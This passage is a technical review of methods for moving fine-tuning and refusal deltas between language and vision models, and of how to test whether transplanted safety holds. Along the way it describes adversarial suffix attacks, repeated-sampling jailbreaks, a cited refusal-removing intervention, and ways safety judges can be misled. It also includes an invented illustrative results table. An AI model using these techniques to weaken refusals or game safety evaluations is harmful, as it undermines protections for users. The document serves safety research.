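The shortcuts around each block cause a subtler problem. After matching, a block's output can be in a different order from the residual stream it joins, so Rinaldi and colleagues insert a reordering into the shortcut. But the target has ordinary shortcuts, which keep a feature in the same coordinate from one layer to the next. If π sends a source feature to coordinate 5 after one block and coordinate 9 after the next, the transported changes from those blocks end up in different coordinates of the target.

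#### A tenth of the gain at best

Rinaldi and colleagues tested TransFusion on two CLIP models of the same size (ViT-B/16), pretrained on the image collections CommonPool and DataComp. The next table shows the target's accuracy and each method's change to it in percentage points, always with α = 1.

| Images | Target alone | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion | Recovered fraction, TransFusion |
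|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 | 0.07 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 | 0.02 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 | 0.01 |

The fractions use the accuracy of the fine-tuned source models in place of the accuracy of a directly trained target. The source models scored 75% on textures and well above 95% on the other three datasets, so the first three fractions, which were calculated with 95%, are slightly too high. Even on satellite images, TransFusion achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain.

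Transporting the vector was better at preventing damage. Adding the house-number vector unchanged also lowered the target's score on ImageNet-R, a set of unrelated pictures, by 16.45 points, while the transported vector lowered it by 0.48. Pairing the heads by singular values contributed to the gains. When Rinaldi and colleagues left the heads in their stored order, the gain on satellite images fell from 4.95 to 2.22 points, and the gain on house numbers almost disappeared.

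With a separate coefficient for each layer, learned from ten labelled images per class, the vector transported by TransFusion gained 10.00 points on satellite images and 10.52 on house numbers. With the same treatment, the unchanged vector gained 7.93 points on satellite images, more than TransFusion had gained there without data, but still lost 15.98 on house numbers.

The text experiments are weak evidence. They used CLIP's text encoder, which does not generate text, and reused the classifier trained on top of the source encoder. That classifier does not fit the target encoder, so the starting scores were near chance. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, TransFusion raised accuracy from 40.94% to 43.43%, still below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

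### Filtering by gradient signs

The gradient-sign method, GradFix, keeps only the entries of τ that point downhill on the target's loss, without matching neurons between the models. For each weight, it computes the downhill direction on each labelled example and takes the majority sign.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* reports results for another pair of ViT-B/16 models, pretrained on the image collections DataComp-XL and LAION-2B. Across five image tasks, the target averaged 54.4% before the transfer and 94.7% after direct fine-tuning. GradFix reached 64.5% with one labelled image per class and 67.6% with five, recovering 0.25 and 0.33 of the gain from direct fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the target on the same images for the same number of steps gave 59.9% and 65.0%.

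It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the source model. To first order, a random vector passed through the same filter would also lower the target's loss, because the labelled examples supply the direction. The paper's control with random signs in the filter gained nothing, which shows that the filter matters but leaves open whether the task vector does.

The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking result. The average rose to 85.7% when the filter took its signs from a directly fine-tuned target, and to 92.9% when every entry of τ also took its sign from that model. In the second case the source contributes only the sizes of the changes, so the result mainly shows that knowing the signs of the correct weight changes is nearly enough.

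GradFix also transferred task vectors from the text model T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, which raised the average on five classification tasks from 43.5% to 58.5%. Direct fine-tuning reached 89.4%. But FLAN-T5 very probably descends from T5 v1.1, so this is not a test of unrelated models. Plain addition failed here too, at 42.1%.

### Learning a rotation from labelled images

Other methods replace the reordering with a rotation, which can blend all the coordinates of a layer. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, transform the weight difference of each layer as

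τ_B = Uᵀ τ_A U

and find the rotation U by gradient descent on the target's classification errors. They used two CLIP-type models (ViT-B/32), pretrained on YFCC100M and LAION400M. For each of eight image tasks, they fine-tuned only the attention matrices of the source and learned the rotations from 100 labelled images.

Adding all eight transformed vectors to the target raised its average accuracy from 51.81% to 71.90%. Without the rotations, accuracy was 51.48%. However, fine-tuning the target directly on the same 800 images gave 72.88%. The recovered fraction relative to that result is 0.95, but it is a poor measure of transfer. It is also not comparable with the fractions for the other methods, which use fine-tuning on the full datasets as the reference.

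These models are 768 dimensions wide, so a rotation has 294,528 free parameters. With that many in each layer, U could learn the task from the labelled images instead of translating what the source had learned. Rotating a random vector in place of the task vector would test this. The formula is also hard to justify as a translation because it uses the same rotation for a matrix's input and output. A query matrix, for example, maps the residual stream to a head's queries. These are different spaces, and nothing ensures that the same rotation aligns both between two models.

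### Separate maps for input and output

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, a 2026 paper from the same group as TransFusion, introduces a method called THESEUS that avoids both problems. It runs the same inputs through the two base models and records what enters and leaves each weight matrix. If x_A and x_B are the activations that enter a matrix in the two models, and y_A and y_B the ones that leave it, the method looks for rotations R_in and R_out with

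x_B ≈ R_in x_A and y_B ≈ R_out y_A

Each rotation has an exact solution by singular value decomposition, as in the matching of residual streams, so the method trains nothing. The transported difference is

τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ

Reading from the right, R_inᵀ converts the target's input into the source's coordinates, τ_A computes the change that fine-tuning made, and R_out converts that change into the target's coordinates. If the input rotation fits exactly, then

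τ_B x_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ R_in x_A = R_out τ_A x_A

so the layer's output changes in the target as it did in the source. In the two-neuron example, R_in simply swaps the neurons and turns the output difference [1, 0] into [0, 1].

The two models can have different widths. If the target is wider, R_in becomes a rectangular matrix that places the source's space inside the target's larger one, and R_inᵀ R_in is still the identity. If the target is narrower, the map has to drop some directions, and the task vector's changes along them are lost.

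THESEUS finds the rotations using task inputs but no labels. The published scores rely on labelled validation data to choose α, though the method is not very sensitive to α. In one series of tests, average accuracy was 71.2% at α = 1 and 73.3% at α = 2.

The paper also includes a control that the previous two methods lack. When a random vector went through the same rotations, the target's average accuracy changed by less than half a point. With the real task vector and the same 32 images per task, accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The gain therefore came from the source's fine-tuning, not the images.

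### Using gradients for the output side

Son and colleagues change one part of this method. They start from how training builds up a weight difference. One step of gradient descent changes a weight matrix by −η g xᵀ, where x is the matrix's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output and η is the step size. Over the whole of fine-tuning,

τ = −Σ η_t g_t x_tᵀ

The input side of τ consists of activations and its output side consists of gradients, so Son and colleagues fit R_in to the activations, as THESEUS does, and R_out to the gradients of the two base models on the same labelled examples. They call the method BiCo and use it with α = 1. The formula for τ is exact only for plain gradient descent. It is only approximate for common optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step of each weight separately.

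If the target were an exact rotated copy of the source, fitting R_out to activations or to gradients would give the same result. For real models the results differ because neither fit is exact. A fit to activations concentrates on directions along which activations vary a lot, while a fit to gradients concentrates on directions that matter for the task. The choice could be important for refusals, which may depend on features that hardly vary in ordinary text.

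With 100 labelled images per task, BiCo raised the average score on eight image tasks from 62.19% to 79.66%, compared with 69.03% for THESEUS. An ablation supports converting both the input and output sides. Converting only the output side gave 70.45%, and converting only the input side gave 61.18%, slightly worse than no transfer.

#### Two sets of scores for the same methods

Both papers tested the earlier methods on the same eight tasks, moving task vectors from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on DataComp-XL to one pretrained on LAION-2B. The table below shows average accuracy, with the recovered fraction in brackets. GradFix, THESEUS and BiCo used five images per class.

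| Method | *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 60.31% | 62.19% |
| Plain addition | 60.60% (0.01) | 54.24% (−0.26) |
| TransFusion | 61.46% (0.04) | 63.74% (0.05) |
| GradFix | 73.34% (0.41) | 70.83% (0.28) |
| THESEUS | 73.73% (0.42) | 68.88% (0.22) |
| BiCo | – | 80.00% (0.58) |
| Direct fine-tuning | 92.32% | 92.88% |

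Plain addition of the weight difference helped in neither paper, but it was harmless in one and harmful in the other, probably because of the scaling factor α. A search on validation data can pick an α so small that the addition does almost nothing, whereas Son and colleagues seem to have added the full vector.

THESEUS also did much worse in Son and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, probably for the same reason, so BiCo's lead may be smaller than it appears in their column. BiCo would still be ahead of the better THESEUS score. TransFusion's result was near zero in both papers, so its gain on satellite images looks like a favourable case.

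#### Models of different sizes

Both methods also work between models of different shapes. In the next table, ViT-B/16+ is wider than ViT-B/16, and ViT-L/14 is wider and deeper. The example counts are per task.

| Source and target | Method | Examples | Target alone | After transfer | Direct fine-tuning | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16+ | THESEUS | 1,600 | 58.76% | 69.48% | 90.39% | 0.34 |
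| ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16+ | BiCo | 100 | 57.66% | 76.54% | 92.90% | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | THESEUS | 320 | 73.63% | 80.24% | 94.59% | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | BiCo | 100 | 72.96% | 83.18% | 94.74% | 0.47 |
| T5-3B to T5-Large | THESEUS | 640 | 57.87% | 79.91% | 87.92% | 0.73 |
| T5-3B to T5-Large | BiCo | 50 | 54.70% | 67.02% | 86.84% | 0.38 |

(Son and colleagues print a starting average of 70.29% for ViT-L/14, but their eight scores average 72.96%, so the gain there is 10.2 points and not the 12.89 that they report.)

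For the deeper target, THESEUS first expands the source from 12 layers to 24 by inserting averages of neighbouring layers. This lowers the source's classification accuracy to 8.5%, but the weight difference computed from the expanded models still helps the target. BiCo reuses each source layer for the nearest target layers.

The T5 rows are the best evidence from text, but they do not show a language model learning to answer in a new way. The transfer changes only the encoder, the part of T5 that processes the input text. A newly trained linear classifier then uses the encoder's output to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier learns from the same examples, and the transfer's advantage shrinks as their number grows. For THESEUS, the advantage fell from 22.0 points with 640 examples to 3.9 with 3,200, partly because the plain encoder had less room to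 improve.

THESEUS also transferred a summarisation task from FLAN-T5 to T5 v1.1, improving the target's score on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries by 36.5% relative to the untouched model. This is one of the few tests on generated text, but the two models probably share a pretrained ancestor, the same one as in the GradFix test.

#### Is it better than fine-tuning on the same examples?

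BiCo needs labelled examples of the task, and anyone who has them can also fine-tune on them. Son and colleagues do not list such fine-tuning among their baselines. In the experiments of Kawamoto and colleagues, it beat the transfer by only one point on average. For a refusal delta, the labelled examples would be harmful requests with suitable refusals, and a few hundred of them would make a small safety dataset.

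A transported vector may be most useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. In the THESEUS paper, a target model that started with the transported vector did as well after 50 steps as the plain target did after 150. With more training, both reached similar results.

### Merging language models with different architectures

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, work with language models that generate text, but they move whole weights instead of a weight difference. They run both models on the same inputs and compute how strongly each pair of coordinates correlates. Optimal transport then turns the correlations into soft matches between coordinates and between layers. With these matches they convert the source's weights to the target's shape and move the target's most active neurons a small way towards them:

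W_new = W_target + α (W_converted − W_target)

The best values of α lay between about 0.05 and 0.15, so the merged model remains mostly the target.

The gains are small. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model as the source and a 1-billion-weight Malaysian Llama model as the target, the target's average score over five groups of school subjects rose from 41.7% to 44.5%, and to 46.5% after further training. A 1-billion-weight source gave 45.9% after the same kind of training, so the larger model's extra knowledge explains little of the improvement. Llama's small models were made by pruning its larger ones, so most of these model pairs are probably related.

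Some of the experiments clearly cross model families. Merging Qwen2.5-7B into a small Llama model for finance raised its average score on three sets of business and economics questions from 32% to 34%, where guessing gives 25%. The Malaysian model and an Indonesian one also improved with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, but those results include further training after the merge. Cui and colleagues did not measure refusals in their main experiments. Moving whole weights would be a poor way to transfer alignment in any case, because it mixes in everything else the source has learned.

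### No known transplant of refusals between families

No published experiment appears to have transported safety training as a weight difference between independently pretrained language models and then measured refusals. An isolated test may exist, but the papers that introduce the transport methods report classification accuracy and, in one case, summary quality.

Two recent papers study closely related questions. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) replaces parts of a base model with the corresponding parts of its own aligned version, for two pairs of models, and measures refusals on four safety benchmarks. Replacing the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as replacing the attention weights. In five of the six series that added aligned blocks step by step, adding more blocks sometimes lowered the refusal rate.

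These results all come from matched pairs, so they are not evidence about unrelated models. But they suggest that a method for transferring refusals would have to carry over the changes to the feed-forward layers accurately, and that a partial transfer could work less well than the fraction of the delta transferred would suggest.

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that an intervention that weakens refusal transfers between eight pairs of different models. The intervention removes refusals rather than installing them, and it does not transplant an alignment delta. Still, if the result holds up, unrelated models represent refusal similarly enough that a refusal delta from one might be converted for use in another.

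The recovered fractions from CLIP may not carry over to refusals, because an image classifier only has to give the right label the highest score, while a refusal has to hold through a whole answer and against rephrased requests. Safety also need not grow in proportion to the delta, as the halved chat vector in Chinese-LLaMA showed, so a half-successful transport of a refusal delta might provide very little safety.

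The rotations may also fit language models less well. Sweeney's best rotation between two Qwen models explained only 15% of the variance in their activations. THESEUS and BiCo also need activations for the same piece of input in both models. When one model has more positions than the other, they stretch one sequence to match the other's length. This is reasonable for image patches, but with two different tokenizers it would pair the activations of different words. One would have to match tokens by the characters they cover instead.

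A first test could avoid the tokenizer problem by using two models with the same architecture and vocabulary but different random starting weights, like the OLMo pair that Zhu and colleagues trained. The result would mean little without two comparisons, one with a random vector of the same size sent through the same rotations, and one with the target model fine-tuned directly on the examples used to find those rotations.

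### Adding a difference in outputs instead

Another way to move fine-tuning between unrelated models avoids the weights altogether. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Sampling*, apply it to diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, a base model and its adapted version each predict the noise in the current image. The difference between their predictions shows what the adaptation changed, and the method adds it to the prediction of a third model:

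ε_new = ε_target + λ(ε_adapted − ε_base)

The coefficient λ sets the strength. Gao and colleagues report consistent improvements in transferring styles, subjects and structure between several versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Some of these versions have layers of different sizes, so a weight difference from one cannot be added directly to another. For example, the layers that read the text prompt have a width of 768 in version 1.5 and 1,024 in version 2.1.

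Proxy tuning, which Gao and colleagues cite as a related idea, does the same for language models. For each possible next token v, it adds the difference between the aligned and base source models' scores to the target's score:

s_new(v) = s_B(v) + s_aligned(v) − s_A(v)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the target's probability for each token by the factor by which alignment changed it in the source, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that only two tokens can start the reply to a harmful request:

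| First word | Source base | Aligned source | Factor | Target base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 10% | 90% | 9 | 20% | 95% |
| "Sure" | 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 80% | 5% |

The target now starts with a refusal almost every time, although none of its weights have changed. The source and target can differ in depth and width, and they need no shared ancestor. Reordering the source's neurons would not matter either, because it leaves every score unchanged. Weight differences therefore require a shared ancestor because each change applies to a specific position inside a network, and methods that don't depend on those positions can still move what alignment has taught one model to another.

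Adding outputs requires the scores to refer to the same tokens, so the models need a common vocabulary or a reliable mapping between their vocabularies. In Delta Sampling, all three models must predict the noise in the same image. All three must also run at every step, which roughly triples the computation if they are equally large. The extra computation is modest when the source is small and the target is large.

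The source models must also be able to process the request. If a harmful question is in a language that only the target can handle, the aligned and base source models may give nearly the same scores, and the target answers as it would without the source models. The method doesn't produce an aligned checkpoint either, so anyone who gets the target's weights and runs them alone has a base model with no safety training.

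## Testing whether the alignment arrived

A transplanted refusal delta should make the target model decline harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones. The best evidence that weight arithmetic can do this comes from the easier problem of repairing an aligned model that lost some of its safety in later fine-tuning. In that case, the vector and the model it repairs descend from the same aligned checkpoint, so their neurons should still match.

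### Repairing fine-tunes of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA, short for Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic. To make the safety vector, they trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to lose its refusals and subtracted the copy from the original:

δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe

They added half of this vector to ten fine-tunes of the chat model, five made with LoRA and five with full fine-tuning. The table gives the average share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

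| Test set | Questions | Original chat model | LoRA | LoRA + vector | Full | Full + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 550 | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 196 | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 200 | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 16.5% | 3.6% |
| DangerousQA | 200 | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 0.8% |

(These averages come from the scores of the individual models. The paper prints lower ones for full fine-tuning on the last two sets, which do not match those scores.)

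Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the rate of harmful answers across all their tests fell from 17.86% to 4.57%. They used some CatQA questions to make the unsafe copy, which makes the CatQA results slightly suspect, but harm fell by a similar proportion on the other three sets. They also left out every answer that GPT-4's content filter blocked from being labelled. If those were mainly the worst answers, the true rates are higher.

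The repair lowered performance by a relative 2.41% for the LoRA models (about 0.8 percentage points) and 0.47% for the others (about 0.1 percentage points). Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated each model on only one test, in its own field, and did not count refusals of harmless requests.

### Adding only part of the vector

A safety vector can also contain changes that harm other abilities. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to filter these out. They run 128 harmful requests through the aligned model and find the directions in which each layer's output varies most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the method in its simplest form adds

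α U Uᵀ δ_safe

Multiplying by U Uᵀ removes any part of the change that would move the layer's output outside those directions.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning. The models in the next table had been fine-tuned to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics.

| Model | Version | Sorting accuracy | Safe replies on CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Fine-tuned | 68% | 12% |
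| Qwen2.5 | + whole vector (RESTA) | 63% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 | + low-rank part (LSSF) | 68% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuned | 63% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 | + whole vector (RESTA) | 25% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | + low-rank part (LSSF) | 64% | 99% |

Adding the whole vector badly damaged the Llama model. Zhou and colleagues added it at full strength, twice the coefficient Bhardwaj and colleagues used, which may explain some of the damage.

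The paper calls the last column a refusal rate, but Llama Guard 3, the classifier used to measure it, only labels replies as safe or unsafe. A model trained to sort questions by topic might reply to a harmful question with the name of a topic, which would be labeled safe and counted as a refusal.

### A refusal direction that survives fine-tuning

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, transfer something much smaller than a weight difference. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the aligned model's average activations on harmful requests and subtracts its average activations on harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction r, which the method writes into a few weight matrices of the fine-tuned model:

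W_new = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π keeps only the directions in which the matrix's output is most active on harmful requests. If the old matrix produced the output h, the new one produces

h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

so the push towards refusal is strong when h resembles the outputs for harmful requests and weak otherwise.

Chhabra and colleagues applied this to five published fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the refusal rate on 1,000 harmless requests.

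| Fine-tune | Plain requests | With adversarial text appended | Requests in the model's own field | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.0% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
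| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

The refusal direction evidently carries over from the aligned model to its descendants. In a simpler version without Π, the chat model's direction lowered the adversarial text's success rate on the medical Llama model from 31% to 4%, while the direction computed from the medical model itself lowered it only to 25%.

The method helped the Llama finance model much less than the two Gemma models. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. They estimated the direction partly from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that they also used for their general safety test, so some requests may appear in both. Every model they tested descends from the aligned model that supplied its direction, so the result cannot show whether the direction would work in an independently pretrained model.

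### What a low harmful-response rate can hide

A transplant can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which rarely helps anyone do harm. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) therefore reports both the share of replies that do not refuse and the share that comply with the harmful request. An incoherent reply counts only in the first.

Judges can also wrongly score a reply as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes incoherent replies that received this score because they contained words from the request. More generally, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the measured effect of a defence depends on how one defines and detects a successful attack.

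The choice of judge can greatly change how safe a model appears. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to convert the weights of unsafe LoRA adapters into safer ones. They scored the same replies from Mistral-7B adapters before conversion in three ways. One classifier marked 54% of the replies as successful attacks, another marked 74%, and a search for refusal phrases found none in 92%.

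They also counted empty, nearly empty and hallucinated replies. Across 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. The share of broken replies hardly changed, from 2.7% to 2.8%, so broken output doesn't explain the improvement. Anyone testing a transplant can make the same check by sorting every reply to a harmful request into harmful, refused or neither. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also uses a judge model to rate both coherence and refusal, and reports that stronger interventions began to make replies less coherent.

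The number of requests matters too. If none of n independent replies is harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The zeros for plain requests in the SPECTRA table come from 100 requests each, so the true rates could be as high as about 3%.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a perfect safety score. Chhabra and colleagues compared SPECTRA with an older method that adds a refusal direction to the model's activations on every request. The older method raised refusals of harmless requests by an average of 94 percentage points, so the models refused almost everything.

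The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A harder test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If the transplant carried over only a reaction to certain words, the model could answer the Alpaca requests but refuse these.

### Loss of general ability

Multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They compared the trained model with a version that received only the low-rank part of the weight difference.

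| Test | Original | After safety training | Low-rank part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies on AdvBench | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 68.3% | 31.4% | 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.7% | 45.8% | 82.4% |

Someone who tested only safety and MMLU would have approved the middle version, even though it had lost nearly half its IFEval score. The ability tests for a transplant should therefore include tasks with written answers and at least one task from the field the target was trained for.

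SPECTRA's effects on long conversations are less clear than its effects on short tests. On a test of multi-turn dialogue, the Gemma finance model's score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, but the Gemma medical model's rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because the models did poorly to begin with.

### Other languages

Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Vietnamese and tested the Chinese and English fine-tunes on it. For the two fully fine-tuned models, the average share of harmful answers fell from 45.5% to 24.1% in Vietnamese and from 31.4% to 8.2% in English. With the original chat model as the reference, the recovered fraction is 0.61 in Vietnamese and 0.79 in English.

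*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal directions taken from English, German or Thai made models comply with fewer harmful requests in other languages, but that more harmful compliance remained in Yoruba. The paper attributes this to safety training never having reached Yoruba, which left the models with little notion of refusal to strengthen in that language. Testers should therefore check a transplant in every language its users will write in. They should also record the language of the reply, since a safety score alone would not have shown that the chat-vector models refused Chinese users in English.

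### Rephrased and repeated requests

Testing only with plain requests can be misleading. In the SPECTRA table, all three Llama fine-tunes refused every plain request before the repair, yet attacks that appended adversarial text succeeded 31% to 66% of the time.

Even a very low harmful rate on several test sets does not guarantee that a model will stay safe when requests are rephrased. The method in *Safe Transformer* (2026) had a 0% harmful rate on CatQA and DangerousQA under four prompt styles. With extra text appended to the AdversarialQA requests, however, its harmful rate rose to around 19%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that these requests differed too much from the training examples.

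Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a user can also repeat the same request until one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals, with an informal manual check finding at least one success for about 42% of the goals. Testing each goal only once would have missed many of these successes.

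### Controls for a transplant

These measurements can show that a model has become safer, but not whether the content of the delta caused the improvement. Determining the cause requires comparison models, tested on the same requests with the same judge.

| Control | Explanation it tests | RESTA | LSSF | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random difference of equal size | Any disturbance of this size lowers the harmful rate | No | No | No |
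| Same difference with neurons shuffled | The delta works even when its changes go to the wrong neurons | No | No | No |
| Difference from an unrelated base of equal shape | Any alignment delta would do, whatever its ancestry | No | No | No |
| Several coefficients | The result depends on one lucky setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct alignment training | The target could not have become any safer | No | Yes | No |

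The random control replaces each weight matrix in the delta with random numbers, scaled so that the matrix keeps the same overall size (its Frobenius norm). This control is easy to beat. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with norm 1 can change an output by as much as the length of the input if its effect is concentrated in one direction. A random matrix with the same norm can change it by at most about 2/√4096, or 3% of that length. Fine-tuning tends to concentrate its changes, so a random delta may do nothing only because its effect is spread over too many directions.

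Shuffling avoids this problem because reordering a matrix's rows and columns does not change how strongly it can act. When the target shares an ancestor with the source, shuffling also reproduces the mismatch expected between independently pretrained models. Ideally, the test uses several different shuffles. Each should cover the neurons, attention heads and residual stream coordinates, because a partly shuffled difference can keep some of its effect, as Sweeney's adapters did.

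The unrelated difference tests whether a shared ancestor helps. Because it comes from real alignment training, it may contain changes that help even without matched neurons, such as those in the rows for chat-format tokens. If it works as well as the intended difference, the shared ancestor had no measurable benefit.

None of the three papers reports any of these first three controls. The closest evidence on safety comes from Arazzi and colleagues. Two of their conversion networks changed the adapters by about the same amount, roughly a quarter of the distance to versions trained with safety data. The network whose changes pointed more closely towards those versions cut successful attacks by 19 to 23 percentage points more than the other and preserved knowledge equally well, so the size of the changes alone cannot explain the difference.

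All three papers tried several coefficients. On one Chinese fine-tune, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that safety rose to the original chat model's level as the coefficient approached 1, while performance stayed nearly constant. If alignment really transferred, refusals should rise over some range of coefficients before ability falls. If the rate of harmful responses falls only when ability does, the cause is more likely damage to the model.

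A model that was aligned directly shows how much improvement was possible. RESTA used the original chat model as its reference, while Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with two methods that use safety data during fine-tuning. Arazzi and colleagues trained each adapter again with safety examples mixed in. On average, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time against the unsafe adapters, 2.0% against the safety-trained ones and 10.5% against the converted ones, so conversion recovered 0.88 of the reduction achieved by safety training.

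### A transplant that is safe only because it is broken

Suppose the target model already follows instructions but often complies with harmful requests. Someone adds a refusal delta and tests the resulting model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. All figures in the next table are invented.

| Model | Harmful reply | Refusal | Neither | Harmless requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
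| Target, unchanged | 70% | 25% | 5% | 90% |
| Target + delta | 6% | 27% | 67% | 31% |
| Target + random difference | 68% | 26% | 6% | 89% |
| Target + shuffled delta | 7% | 24% | 69% | 29% |
| Target, directly aligned | 5% | 93% | 2% | 88% |

The transplant's recovered fraction is (6 − 70)/(5 − 70) = 0.98 when measured by harmful replies, but only (27 − 25)/(93 − 25) = 0.03 when measured by refusals. Harmful replies became rare because the model now answers most requests, including harmless ones, with nonsense.

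The shuffled delta shows that the effect is not specific to the delta's content, because it lowers harmful replies just as much even though its changes go to the wrong neurons. The random difference alone would have suggested the opposite, because it leaves the target almost unchanged. Reading twenty of the replies would have raised the same suspicion in a few minutes.
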